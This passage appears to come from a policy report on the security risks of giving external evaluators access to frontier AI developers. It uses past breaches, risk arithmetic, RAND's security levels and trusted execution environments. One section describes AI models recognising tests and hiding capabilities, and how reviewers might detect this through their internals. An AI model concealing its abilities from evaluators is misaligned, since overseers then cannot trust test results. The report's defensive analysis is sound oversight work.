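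The regulators accepted much of this in July 2026. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets a bank tell its examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into its systems. If the examiners agree, they may read the documents at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version. They can still take a copy afterwards if their superiors approve. The agencies also promised to warn affected banks within 72 hours of establishing that a material breach had probably occurred and which banks it affected.

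The industry wanted stronger protections. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that examiners view most sensitive material on systems the bank controls, or hear about it in an oral briefing. It also recommends that banks not share penetration test results outside the firm at all, which would leave examiners having to trust a bank's description of its own defences.

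The OCC breach is good evidence against emailing penetration test results to a regulator, but much weaker evidence against letting an examiner read them at the bank. After a breach at an evaluator, AI developers could overlook this distinction and withhold material that a reviewer could have read safely on the developers' own machines.

Better channels for sending documents can also have flaws. After the email breach, the OCC had the security company Mandiant check the agency's online portal for banks, BankNet, and its system for transferring large files. In February 2026 an outside researcher reported a vulnerability that affected both. The OCC fixed it the next day, suspended the systems while it searched months of logs, and found that nobody but the researcher had got in (OCC, 2026).

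### The intrusion into chemical plants' security records

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a programme to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. Plants that held more than a set quantity of these chemicals had to tell CISA what they stored and how. High-risk plants also submitted a vulnerability assessment and a security plan, which could cover fences, alarms and the location of security features. CISA kept all this in an online system, along with personal details of people it had checked for terrorist links.

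In January 2024 an intruder installed a web shell, a small program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti device connected to the system. CISA (2024) told the plants that the intruder had used the web shell several times over two days, but it found no sign that the intruder had got past the device or taken any data. The records were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys.

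No harm to a plant has been shown, and the encryption is a good reason to think the assessments stayed secret. CISA still warned that someone might have seen them. Although it had not found a theft, it classed the intrusion as a major incident because of the number of people and organisations at risk, as its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains.

CISA's warning covered submissions from June 2007 to July 2023, so some of the files it still held may have been more than 16 years old. An old staff list is of little use to an attacker, but an old plant layout may still be largely accurate. An outside reviewer's old files on frontier AI would also vary in how useful they were to an attacker.

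The plants waited almost five months for an official warning, which CISA sent on 20 June. The Record had already reported the incident in March (*CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*). CISA had never collected the addresses of the people it had checked for terrorist links. This protected their addresses, but it also meant that CISA couldn't contact them and had to ask the plants to do it.

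The case can't show whether a breach makes companies less willing to share information, because the latest submissions CISA listed were already six months old when the intruder got in.

### American intelligence and the weapons inspections in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and dismantling Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s. Its inspectors visited Iraqi installations and monitored some of them with cameras. American intelligence services used this access to eavesdrop on Iraq, apparently in two ways.

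UNSCOM knew about the first operation, in which inspectors installed radio equipment to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. A Washington Post article of January 1999, reposted online by Klevnas, reports that the equipment let the United States monitor the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, on and off, for nearly three years. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM, said he accepted American help because he hoped to learn the full truth about Iraq's weapons programmes, according to a Boston Globe article archived by Global Policy Forum. His successor, Richard Butler, denied handing an intelligence operation over to the Americans.

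The second route was hidden from UNSCOM. Gellman (1999), citing American officials and documents, reported that the United States had placed agents and spying equipment in the inspection teams for three years to listen to the Iraqi military. By all accounts, UNSCOM neither authorised this nor benefited from it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* adds that the Americans had rigged the equipment that was installed in 1996 to handle pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. Former inspectors also described an eavesdropping device that undercover agents planted in Baghdad in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spies' Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq* (2002). Its signals left the country disguised among other UN data.

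Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and the US government maintained that it had eavesdropped only in cooperation with UNSCOM. The Irish Times' *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges* reports that an unidentified American official conceded that the United States had collected some military information while taking part in inspections. The evidence for the known route is therefore strong. Several accounts also support the hidden route, but the evidence for it is weaker.

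The reports damaged both Iraq's secrecy and the inspections. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) found that officials worried the affair could harm other UN disarmament work. UN inspectors last worked in Iraq in 1998, before the main stories appeared in 1999, so the reports can't have ended the inspections. But they probably made it harder for the inspectors to return, and the inspectors still hadn't returned by October 2002.

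### When a reviewer belongs to a government

Intruders broke into systems at the OCC and CISA, and both agencies could respond by closing an account or taking a system offline. In UNSCOM's case, the people who spied on Iraq and the equipment they used were there with the commission's permission.

A government AI institute could pose this risk more directly than UNSCOM did. UNSCOM served the whole UN, so the United States had to act covertly. At a national institute, the same government employs the reviewers and runs the intelligence services. That government could ask for what the reviewers had learned, and the country's laws might require the institute to comply. There appears to be no public evidence that the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart has passed a developer's secrets to intelligence services.

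A government might want a developer's training methods for its own projects. It might also want to know about a weakness in a model that foreign officials use. A safety institute should report such a weakness so that the developer can fix it, but an intelligence service might prefer to leave it unfixed. If the institute didn't report it, the developer might never find out that the institute had known.

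The risk a reviewer adds depends on what its government could obtain anyway. The US government may already be able to get an American developer's internal records through court orders and other legal demands, even without a review by an American institute. Admitting a British institute creates a newer exposure, since Britain has less power to demand those records. But Britain is an ally and wants continued access, so it has a reason not to abuse the arrangement.

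After the Iraq revelations, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. This would reduce divided loyalties in an international team. It would help much less at a national institute, whose employees already work for that country's government. A developer could instead require the institute to agree in writing to use findings only for safety work. It could also have the institute's reviewers use the developer's own computers, which would at least keep out rigged equipment like that in Iraq.

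### Microsoft's inquiry into its security partners

A government can also obtain secrets from private companies that are subject to its laws. Microsoft faced this possibility in 2025, when it investigated whether someone had misused information from its Active Protections Program. Through the programme, Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its software so that they can protect their customers. Like AI evaluators, these companies hold descriptions of weaknesses that may not yet be fixed, though they don't oversee Microsoft.

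The flaw was in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. A researcher had demonstrated it at a hacking contest in May. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that partners received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that attacks began as early as 7 July. Microsoft released its patch on 8 July, according to ProPublica, but the hackers found a way around it.

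The dates make a leak plausible. Attackers commonly discover flaws by studying patches, but the first attackers can't have discovered this one that way because the patch wasn't out yet. They might still have found it independently or learned of it through someone connected with the contest. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry, so a leak from the programme remains unproven.

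Cyber Security News reports that the attacks compromised more than 400 systems and reached the US Department of Energy, which described itself as "minimally impacted." This damage counts against the programme only if a partner was the source. The cause of an earlier leak is clearer. The same outlet reports that in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPtech, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement by leaking code that exploited a Windows flaw.

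Microsoft kept the programme going but stopped giving some partners working examples of how to exploit a flaw. About a dozen Chinese companies now get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) explains that the change covers companies in any country that requires them to report vulnerabilities to the government. A partner in such a country could pass on a flaw simply by obeying the law.

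An AI developer could also describe a weakness to a reviewer in general terms until the developer has a fix. That would be enough for a reviewer who only needs to know the weakness exists, but one who has to confirm that the fix works would need the actual method of attack, or would have to rediscover it.

### What transfers to AI reviews

The banks' main remedy was to let examiners read documents on the banks' own systems. This would have worked better in some of the four cases than in others.

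| Case | Who got in or misused access | Would reading on the owner's systems have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | An unidentified intruder | Yes, for banks' documents; no, for examiners' own emails about them |
| CISA | An unidentified intruder, with no theft found | Yes, because CISA's system would have held far fewer files |
| UNSCOM | American intelligence services | No, because the inspectors were already on site |
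| Microsoft | Unproven | Only partly, because partners use the details to build their own products |

The remedy suits AI reviews when the main concern is theft by outsiders, but it does little against a reviewer's own government. It also shifts some power to the developer, whose systems can record every page a reviewer opens. A reviewer who suspects the developer of hiding something may not want to reveal which files look suspicious.

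AI developers can respond to a breach more drastically than banks can. A bank that stops emailing its regulator still has to admit examiners. Most reviews of frontier models depend on the developer's consent, so a developer could end one. After a breach of the same size, the public could therefore lose more oversight of AI than it did of banking.

The material in the four cases also differs from frontier AI material. The bank and chemical records are the closest to safety evidence. None of the material resembles a file of model weights, so the cases are poor evidence about the theft of weights. They are slightly better evidence about the theft of training methods, which can also fit in an email.

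### Why known breaches don't give a rate

These cases show that well-funded overseers can lose control of other people's secrets, but not how often this happens. Calculating a breach rate would require the number of breaches and the number of reviews, or years of review, in which one could have occurred, and neither number is known.

Known breaches are not a representative sample. Examinations in which nothing leaked rarely make the news, and outsiders revealed some of the known breaches. Microsoft, not the OCC, noticed the intruder in the OCC's mailboxes, and the public learned of the spying in Iraq from journalists. US law required the OCC and CISA to report major incidents, but a private evaluator may be able to keep one secret. Public records may therefore make government bodies look less secure than private ones.

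Suppose four breaches are public. If half of all breaches become public and there were 10,000 years of review in total, the rate is 4 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.08% a year. If only one in twenty becomes public and there were 1,000 years of review, the rate is 4 ÷ (0.05 × 1,000), or 8% a year. The same four breaches are consistent with both rates, which differ by a factor of 100.

There is no obvious way to count even a single breach. The OCC's was one intrusion at one regulator, but it lasted 21 months and might have exposed documents from hundreds of banks. Rates per regulator, per bank and per year would differ greatly, and none would apply directly to an AI evaluator with thirty staff and a handful of clients.

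A confidential register of every AI review, including the uneventful ones, would be more useful than a longer list of scandals. If the register covered 300 independent years of review without a breach, we could say with 95% confidence that the yearly rate was below about 1%, using the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of years. But the register would miss breaches that nobody had noticed, and an intrusion like the OCC's would have been recorded as no breach for its first 21 months.

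## Whether reviewers are a meaningful share of weight-theft risk

Without a breach rate, nobody can say how likely a thief is to get a model's weights through a reviewer, but a developer can still compare reviewers with everyone else who might expose the weights. One plausible argument is that reviewers add very little risk because most reviews don't involve weights, there are far fewer reviewers than staff and suppliers, and reviewers' access is no looser than that of staff. The strength of this argument depends on how well the developer guards the other routes to the weights.

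### Adding up the routes

Suppose a thief could get the weights by several separate routes, such as bribing an employee, breaking into a cloud provider or hacking the developer directly. Each route has its own yearly chance of success, p₁, p₂ and so on. If the routes are independent, the earlier formula for a team of reviewers gives the total risk, with routes in place of people and a different probability for each:

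1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the yearly chance of theft is 2% through employees, 1.5% through suppliers and 1.5% through direct hacking, the total chance is 4.9%, slightly less than the sum of 5% because two routes might succeed in the same year.

The reviewer share is the part of the total that would disappear if reviewers had no access:

(risk with reviewers − risk without reviewers) ÷ risk with reviewers

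The subtraction removes thefts that would have happened anyway, such as one by an attacker who took over the developer's whole login system and used a reviewer's account when an engineer's would have worked as well.

Suppose that the reviewer route has a 0.1% yearly chance of success and that all other routes together have a 5% chance. Reviewers then account for about 2% of the total risk, which is about 5.1%. If the developer improves its security until the other routes have only a 0.5% chance, the reviewer share rises to about 17%, even though the reviewer route still has a 0.1% chance.

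| All other routes | Total with reviewers | Added by reviewers | Reviewer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.08% | 0.08 points | 0.4% |
| 5% | 5.10% | 0.10 points | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0.60% | 0.10 points | 17% |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.10 points | 67% |

All these figures are illustrative. They show that nobody can estimate the reviewer share by studying reviewers alone.

### RAND's list of ways to steal weights

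*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public account of the other routes to weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including security staff at frontier developers and in government. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords and out-of-date software to bribery, tampered chips and soldiers seizing a data centre.

RAND's list of attack techniques has no separate entry for reviewers, but an attacker could use several of the techniques against them. For example, an attacker could compromise a vendor that has access to the developer's information, or find an extra copy of the weights that is less carefully guarded than the main one. RAND warns that an attacker can use such a copy to get around otherwise comprehensive security, and that heavy spending on defenses against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

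RAND also sets out five security levels for weights. The levels for algorithmic insights described earlier follow the same ladder of attackers.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Access logs; logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers; tracking of copies; a security test by outsiders |
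| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that make copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access |

Much of RAND's advice is to limit the number of copies of the weights and the number of people authorised to access them. At the third security level, researchers can't freely make copies for their own work. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. No third-party service may have access to the weights.

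The experts disagreed about how far a developer should cut the number of people authorised to access its weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure without an aggressive cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

### How secure developers are now

No developer appears to have published how many of its staff can access its weights, so outsiders can't compare any company with RAND's limits. General commitments are easier to find. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists weight security among the components they share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers promise to secure weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others make no public security commitment.

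The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly the third of RAND's security levels. This is one commentator's judgement, not the result of an inspection. A company could also meet most of that level's requirements and still leave one copy of its weights badly protected.

If that judgement is roughly right, developers can resist most criminals but not a determined state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and RAND considered its fifth level impossible to achieve in 2024. So the risk from routes that don't involve reviewers is probably substantial, at least when the thief is a state.

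This supports the view that reviewers account for a small share of weight-theft risk today, but the reason is not reassuring. If reviewers account for only 2% of a developer's risk, that may be because the developer has left many other ways to steal the weights.

### Most reviews don't involve weights

Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Reviewers who work this way can't lose weights because they never have access to them. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement from OpenAI that it did not distribute unreleased weights to anyone except its partner Microsoft, and that third parties used its most capable models through an API. The statement is old, but the deeper access that OpenAI later described for GPT-5 didn't include weights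 either.

Both customers and reviewers can learn about a model's weights by sending it enough queries. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. Its experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A reviewer adds to this risk only by having something customers lack, such as higher query limits, more detailed outputs or a model that isn't yet on sale.

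The exceptions are a more serious problem for the argument, because one review that involves weights can account for most of the risk even if most reviews don't involve them. Suppose a developer allows 50 reviews by query, each with a 0.001% chance of losing the weights, and one review in which the reviewer keeps a copy of the weights on a home server, with the 2.4% chance assumed earlier. The 50 reviews would add about 0.05% in total, so the remaining one would account for about 98% of the reviewers' risk.

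The few known losses suggest that reviews that give outsiders a copy of the weights should be treated separately from other reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. One of these was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked after Meta had sent copies to outside researchers. One or two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

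Reviews of this kind could become more common. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to model internals when an audit requires it. RAND notes that popular software for studying a model's internals needs full access to the weights, which is forbidden at RAND's third security level. A developer at that level would have to refuse such a study, build safer tools for it, or confine it to an isolated network.

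### Reviewers are few

METR has six people inside Anthropic. Any large developer has far more employees, contractors and cloud technicians than reviewers, and spies can approach all of them. Intruders have also reached leading AI companies without going through a reviewer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

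However, reviewers should be compared with the people who can reach the weights, since most employees shouldn't be able to. Six reviewers make up 0.6% of the group if they join 1,000 people with the same access, 11% if they join 50 (RAND's limit for direct work on an isolated network), and 23% if they join the 20 people who can make copies. If everyone in a group is equally easy to compromise, the reviewers' share of the risk from that group is roughly the same as their share of its members.

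Few reviewers are likely to get such access now. But the calculation shows that having many employees doesn't necessarily make reviewers a small share of a developer's risk. A company with thousands of employees, but only 20 people who can copy the weights, should compare its reviewers with those 20.

Cloud providers are harder to compare by headcount, because their staff control the machines. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation its fourth level requires. A developer that rents ordinary cloud servers may therefore face a large risk from its provider, whether or not it gives reviewers access.

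Mandatory audits could greatly increase the number of reviewers, and Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of audit providers. If ten reviewing organisations each carried the 0.1% risk of theft used in the example, their combined risk would be about 1%. That would be about 16% of the total risk if other routes carried a 5% risk, and about two-thirds if other routes carried a 0.5% risk.

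A law could increase the number of auditors without giving any of them access to the weights. An auditor who checks whether a company reported its incidents on time, for example, adds nothing to the risk of weight theft if the records are on a separate system. The risk is therefore better judged by how many auditors can reach the weights than by how many there are. A law would be dangerous if it demanded deep access quickly without setting a security standard, since the newest auditors would probably have the weakest defences. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors, which could include such a standard.

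### Reviewers' access is no looser than that of staff

This premise is most convincing for reviewers inside a company, such as METR's six-person team at Anthropic. A thief who compromised a member of that team should gain no more access than a thief who compromised one of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Nothing guarantees the same treatment elsewhere. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes standards for access to frontier models as fragmented, with AI companies setting them ad hoc for different outsiders. The theft of METR's key and the reported use of Mythos through a vendor's systems show that outsiders may work under different controls from staff.

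RAND's examples from other industries show that a minor supplier can cause great damage, so estimating risk by headcount can understate it. Thieves broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that served the American retailer Target, then used the contractor's access to reach Target's network. The breach exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

RAND's third level requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to match the developer's security. A small evaluator could meet that requirement most easily by having its staff use the developer's machines.

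Equal treatment would also impose duties that reviewers might resist. At the third level, employees with access to weights undergo extensive screening every six months. An evaluator might reasonably object to a developer investigating the private lives of people who are about to criticise it. Another organisation could do the screening and tell the developer only whether each person passed.

Holding reviewers to the same rules as staff protects the weights only as well as those rules do. RAND's second security level doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. If any engineer can steal the weights, a reviewer with the same access can too.

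### When an attacker picks the easiest route

A thief with limited time will choose the easiest route, which may be through the reviewer. The formula doesn't account for this choice because it gives every route a fixed chance of success, as if thieves tried them all.

Suppose a spy can make only one attempt, with an 8% chance of success through an employee and 10% through a reviewer. The spy chooses the reviewer. If the developer had no reviewers, the spy would turn to the employee, and the risk would fall from 10% to 8%. The reviewer share is therefore 20%. The formula for independent routes would give 53%, because it doesn't account for the spy switching to the employee.

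If the reviewer route had only a 5% chance of success, the spy would go through the employee whether or not the reviewer existed, so the reviewer share would be zero. The independent formula would still give 37%. A developer facing this kind of attacker gains a lot from making reviewers slightly harder to compromise than its staff, but almost nothing from making them harder still.

States don't always have to choose a single target. RAND notes that they build hacking tools and reuse them, so an extra attempt costs them much less than the first. A well-funded intelligence service could target an employee, a reviewer and a cloud provider in the same month, which is closer to the formula's assumption.

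The reviewers' share of the risk also depends on the attacker. Suppose a developer is at RAND's third security level, which keeps out most criminals but not the best state hackers. Other routes give a state a 5% chance of stealing the weights and a criminal gang a 0.1% chance, while the reviewer route gives each of them a 0.1% chance. Reviewers then account for about 2% of the risk from the state and about half of the risk from the gang, so an estimate of their share should specify the attacker.

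### Why the share can't decide whether to grant access

A rule that let developers admit reviewers only if the reviewers' share of the risk stayed below 5% would penalize good security. In the earlier example, the developer with a 5% risk from other routes could admit reviewers, because their share is 2%. The developer that had cut the risk from those routes to 0.5% would have to refuse them, because their share is 17%. A developer that wanted to keep reviewers out could also blame them for the 17% share, even though it is that high because the other risks are low.

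The added risk, about 0.1 percentage points in both cases, is a better basis for a decision. How much it matters depends on the damage a theft would do. It matters a great deal for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but hardly at all for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish next month.

A risk that makes up a small share of the total may also be easy to reduce. If a developer could halve the 0.1% by closing old accounts on time, it should do so, even though the total would fall only from about 5.10% to 5.05%. Security teams usually make progress through many small fixes like this.

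Reviewers may also reduce the risk from other routes. Brundage and colleagues include information security among the subjects that auditors should examine. Suppose a reviewer adds a 0.1% chance of theft but finds a flaw whose repair cuts the risk from other routes from 5% to 4.5%. The total risk is then about 4.6%, compared with 5% without the reviewer. The reviewer share is about −9%, which means that refusing the review would have left the developer more exposed to theft.

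RAND's advice relies on outside testers to find weaknesses before a thief does. Its second security level requires an accredited outside organisation to test the system, and its third gives an elite outside team the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. These testers get more dangerous access than most safety reviewers do. A safety reviewer who only measures a model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't find such weaknesses, so a developer can't assume that every review improves security enough to offset the risk of giving access.

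### What it would take to estimate the share

There appears to be no published estimate of the reviewer share, and Hurel and colleagues call the security risks of outside access "poorly mapped".

RAND's report scores each attack vector from 1 to 5 for attackers of different strengths. A score represents the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Converting these scores into a yearly probability of theft from a frontier developer would also require knowing how often attackers try and how the steps combine.

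A real estimate would need four kinds of data:

- how many employees, suppliers, cloud technicians and reviewers can reach the weights, by what means and for how long
- how often attackers compromise people or accounts in each group, including near misses
- how often a compromised account in each group leads to the weights
- how often criminals and states try each route.

Developers could collect the first kind from their own records and share the totals with a regulator without naming anyone. The second kind is harder to collect because many incidents never become public. National security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they know of never became public.

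For the third, a developer could hire testers to attack it from different starting points. One team would begin with a reviewer's laptop and account, another with an engineer's, and another with a cloud technician's. Comparing their results would show whether security is no looser for reviewers than for staff. The tests would be less useful for proving that a route is very safe. If 20 independent attempts from a reviewer's account all failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success was below about 14%.

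The fourth depends partly on governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified information about threats that governments have. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign service has begun targeting evaluators. A private warning to the evaluators would then be more useful than any published percentage.

Until such data exist, reviewers' share of the risk is better given as a range than as a single figure. When the thief is a state, a share of a few percent or less seems plausible if reviewers can only query the model and the developer has RAND's third level of security. The share could be well over half if the review sends a copy of the weights to a less secure organisation. These estimates are judgements based on the arguments above, and measurements could easily overturn them.

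### Separate estimates for weights, know-how and safety evidence

A reviewer who poses little risk to weights can still pose a major risk to other material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set separate security levels for weights and algorithmic insights, and say a developer might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. The chance of theft by routes other than reviewers would then differ greatly between the two, so reviewers' share of the risk would differ too.

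The table gives an invented example for one developer in one year. For insights and safety evidence, "share" means the part of the total leak probability that would disappear without reviewers.

| Material | All other routes | Reviewer route | Reviewer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| A training method that hundreds of staff know | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| Test logs and risk assessments | 2% | 2% | 49% |

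The training method is ten times as likely to leak through a reviewer as the weights are, but reviewers' share of the risk is about the same for both because so many employees could also leak the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated human routes, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers of every strength. Reviewers' share would be larger for a method that only a few employees knew, as in the earlier example of people who leave for rivals.

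Reviewers account for a larger share of the risk to safety evidence than to other material because they handle safety evidence most. All of the risk to a reviewer's own unpublished findings comes from the review, since the document wouldn't exist without it. But the weaknesses it describes would still exist, and an attacker might find them independently. Refusing the review would avoid the risk of the document being stolen, but the developer wouldn't learn what the reviewer would have found.

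Combining the three rows would be misleading. If the leaks are independent, the chance that the developer loses at least one of the three materials is about 37%, and reviewers account for about 5% of that chance. The 5% figure doesn't describe any one of the materials, and it counts a leaked test log the same as a stolen model. The estimates also overlap, because weights can reveal training methods, so any route through reviewers to the weights belongs in the estimate for insights too.

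## Giving a reviewer only what the question needs

A developer can allow a review and still reduce the risk to weights, know-how and safety evidence by applying least privilege. Under this security rule, each person gets only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. A reviewer usually checks a claim about safety, so the developer and reviewer need to agree on that claim before they discuss access.

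Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare what the developer wants to keep private with what the evaluator needs. The two sides conflict only where these overlap, and a reviewer can often reduce the overlap by asking for the same evidence in a different form. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that has seen them could train its model to pass.

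### From a claim to the end of access

The two sides can work out the access in six steps:

1. **State the claim.** "Our model is safe" is too vague to check. "We tested the released version for hacking ability before 1 June, and it scored below our limit" gives a version, a test, a date and a limit.
2. **List what would show it to be false.** For this claim, that could be a missing record, a later date, a different version or a higher score.
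3. **Choose the least revealing evidence that could show any of these things.** A dated score reveals less than a transcript, and a transcript reveals less than the weights. A letter of assurance from the developer reveals almost nothing, but it would read the same whether the claim was true or false.
4. **Fix the people, place, time and copying.** The agreement names the reviewers and the machines they will use, sets an end date and lists anything they may take away.
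5. **Agree how the reviewer can ask for more.** Both sides should know in advance who decides, how quickly and on what grounds.
6. **Revoke access and confirm deletion.** The developer closes every account and key. The reviewer lists everywhere the files went, including backups, and confirms in writing that it has deleted them.

Since the developer usually can't check the deletion, it should forbid copies in step four unless the reviewer can't answer the question without them.

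### Whether a developer ran a required test before release

If a safety framework requires a test of hacking ability before each release, a developer breaks its promise by skipping the test, running it too late or running it on a different model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may be tempted to swap versions, because the most commercially useful model may not be the one that does best in a safety review. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that distinguishes it from other versions but reveals nothing else about it.

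A dishonest developer could attach the right identifier to the wrong model. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, makes this harder because even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The developer can record the hash of the weights alongside the test result, and the reviewer can later compare it with the hash of the model that customers use, without seeing the weights themselves. Developers often compress a model before they sell access to it, which changes the hash, so the records also have to link the compressed version to the original.

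The reviewer still needs some assurance that the developer calculated the hash and wrote the record honestly. Three methods could provide it without access to the model's internals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove that particular automated tests ran at regular intervals during training. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which protected hardware runs a benchmark and signs the result, which then goes into a public registry. Without such hardware, a reviewer can read the original computer logs on the developer's premises and repeat part of the test through ordinary queries.

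### Whether a model has a capability its tests missed

A model may score low because it lacks an ability, because the test was poorly designed or because the model concealed what it can do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. A reviewer who sees only the answers may then be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is hiding it.

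The reviewer should still begin with queries, giving the model more attempts, better tools and a version that doesn't refuse. If there is still a specific reason for doubt, the next step is what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run processes on the model's internals but can't copy its parameters. The reviewer might use several techniques:

- Recording activations, the temporary numbers that the model produces as it works on a question, can reveal patterns that don't appear in its answer.
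- Steering changes some of those numbers while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes.
- Calculating gradients shows which small changes to an input would most affect the output.
- Fine-tuning on the developer's servers can bring out a hidden ability, and the altered copy can stay there.

For example, a reviewer might find an activation pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and run the hacking test again. If the score rose from 10% to 60%, the original result would have been badly misleading. The reviewer could leave with the two scores and a description of the method, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

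### Whether the weights are well protected

A reviewer can check how well a developer guards its weights without access to them. Suppose the developer claims that no more than 20 people can copy the weights, that it keeps a register of every copy and that an alarm goes off if anyone moves a very large file. The reviewer can check the list of permissions in the live system, search for unregistered copies and interview the people who run the servers.

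The developer can test the alarm with a decoy, a file of random numbers that is the same size as the weights and has the same protection. Hired testers then try to steal it. If they succeed, the developer learns what to repair without losing anything of value.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists weight protection among the things that evaluators inside a company could assess. They could cross-check the evidence and see whether staff follow the required practices, instead of relying on documents the developer chooses to share. For instance, a policy might require two people to approve each copy of the weights, while engineers routinely approve their own requests.

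A list of unfixed gaps would help a thief, so the reviewer should read this evidence on the developer's machines and leave the details there until the developer has fixed the gaps. Of the three questions, only the one about a missed capability might require access to the model's internals.

### Running the reviewer's code beside the model

The simplest way for a reviewer to study a model's internals without copying the model is to send the developer a program. The reviewer writes and debugs the program on a public model, and the developer inspects it, runs it on its own servers and returns the results.

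Having the developer run the reviewer's program protects the weights well, but it lets the developer see the reviewer's test. The reviewer also has to trust that the developer ran the program unchanged, on the right model, and returned the true results. That may be acceptable for routine research, but it is a serious weakness when the reviewer is checking whether the developer is honest.

### Trusted execution environments

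A trusted execution environment (TEE) can reduce the need for trust on both sides. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it as an isolated part of a computer system that encrypts data in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The data should stay secret even if an attacker controls the computer's operating system.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what is running inside:

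1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the TEE starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory. The machine's owner sees only scrambled data.
3. The system calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
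4. The hashes go into a signed report, called an attestation. The outsider supplies a fresh random number for the report, so the operator can't pass off an old one as new.
5. The outsider compares the hashes with those of software they trust, and sends data only if every one matches.

The attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A genuine chip would also sign a report about a program that copied every secret to an outside server. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be public, to have remote logins disabled, and to be built so that anyone can reproduce it exactly from its source code.

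For a review, the developer uploads the weights and the reviewer uploads the test. Both approve the code, then the TEE runs it and releases only the agreed result. Approving the code is difficult if it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not sending a message over a network.

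The approved list stops hidden code from sending out the reviewer's questions. It doesn't prove that the hidden code runs the same model in the same way as the service customers use, so the reviewer still needs to check the version.

### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

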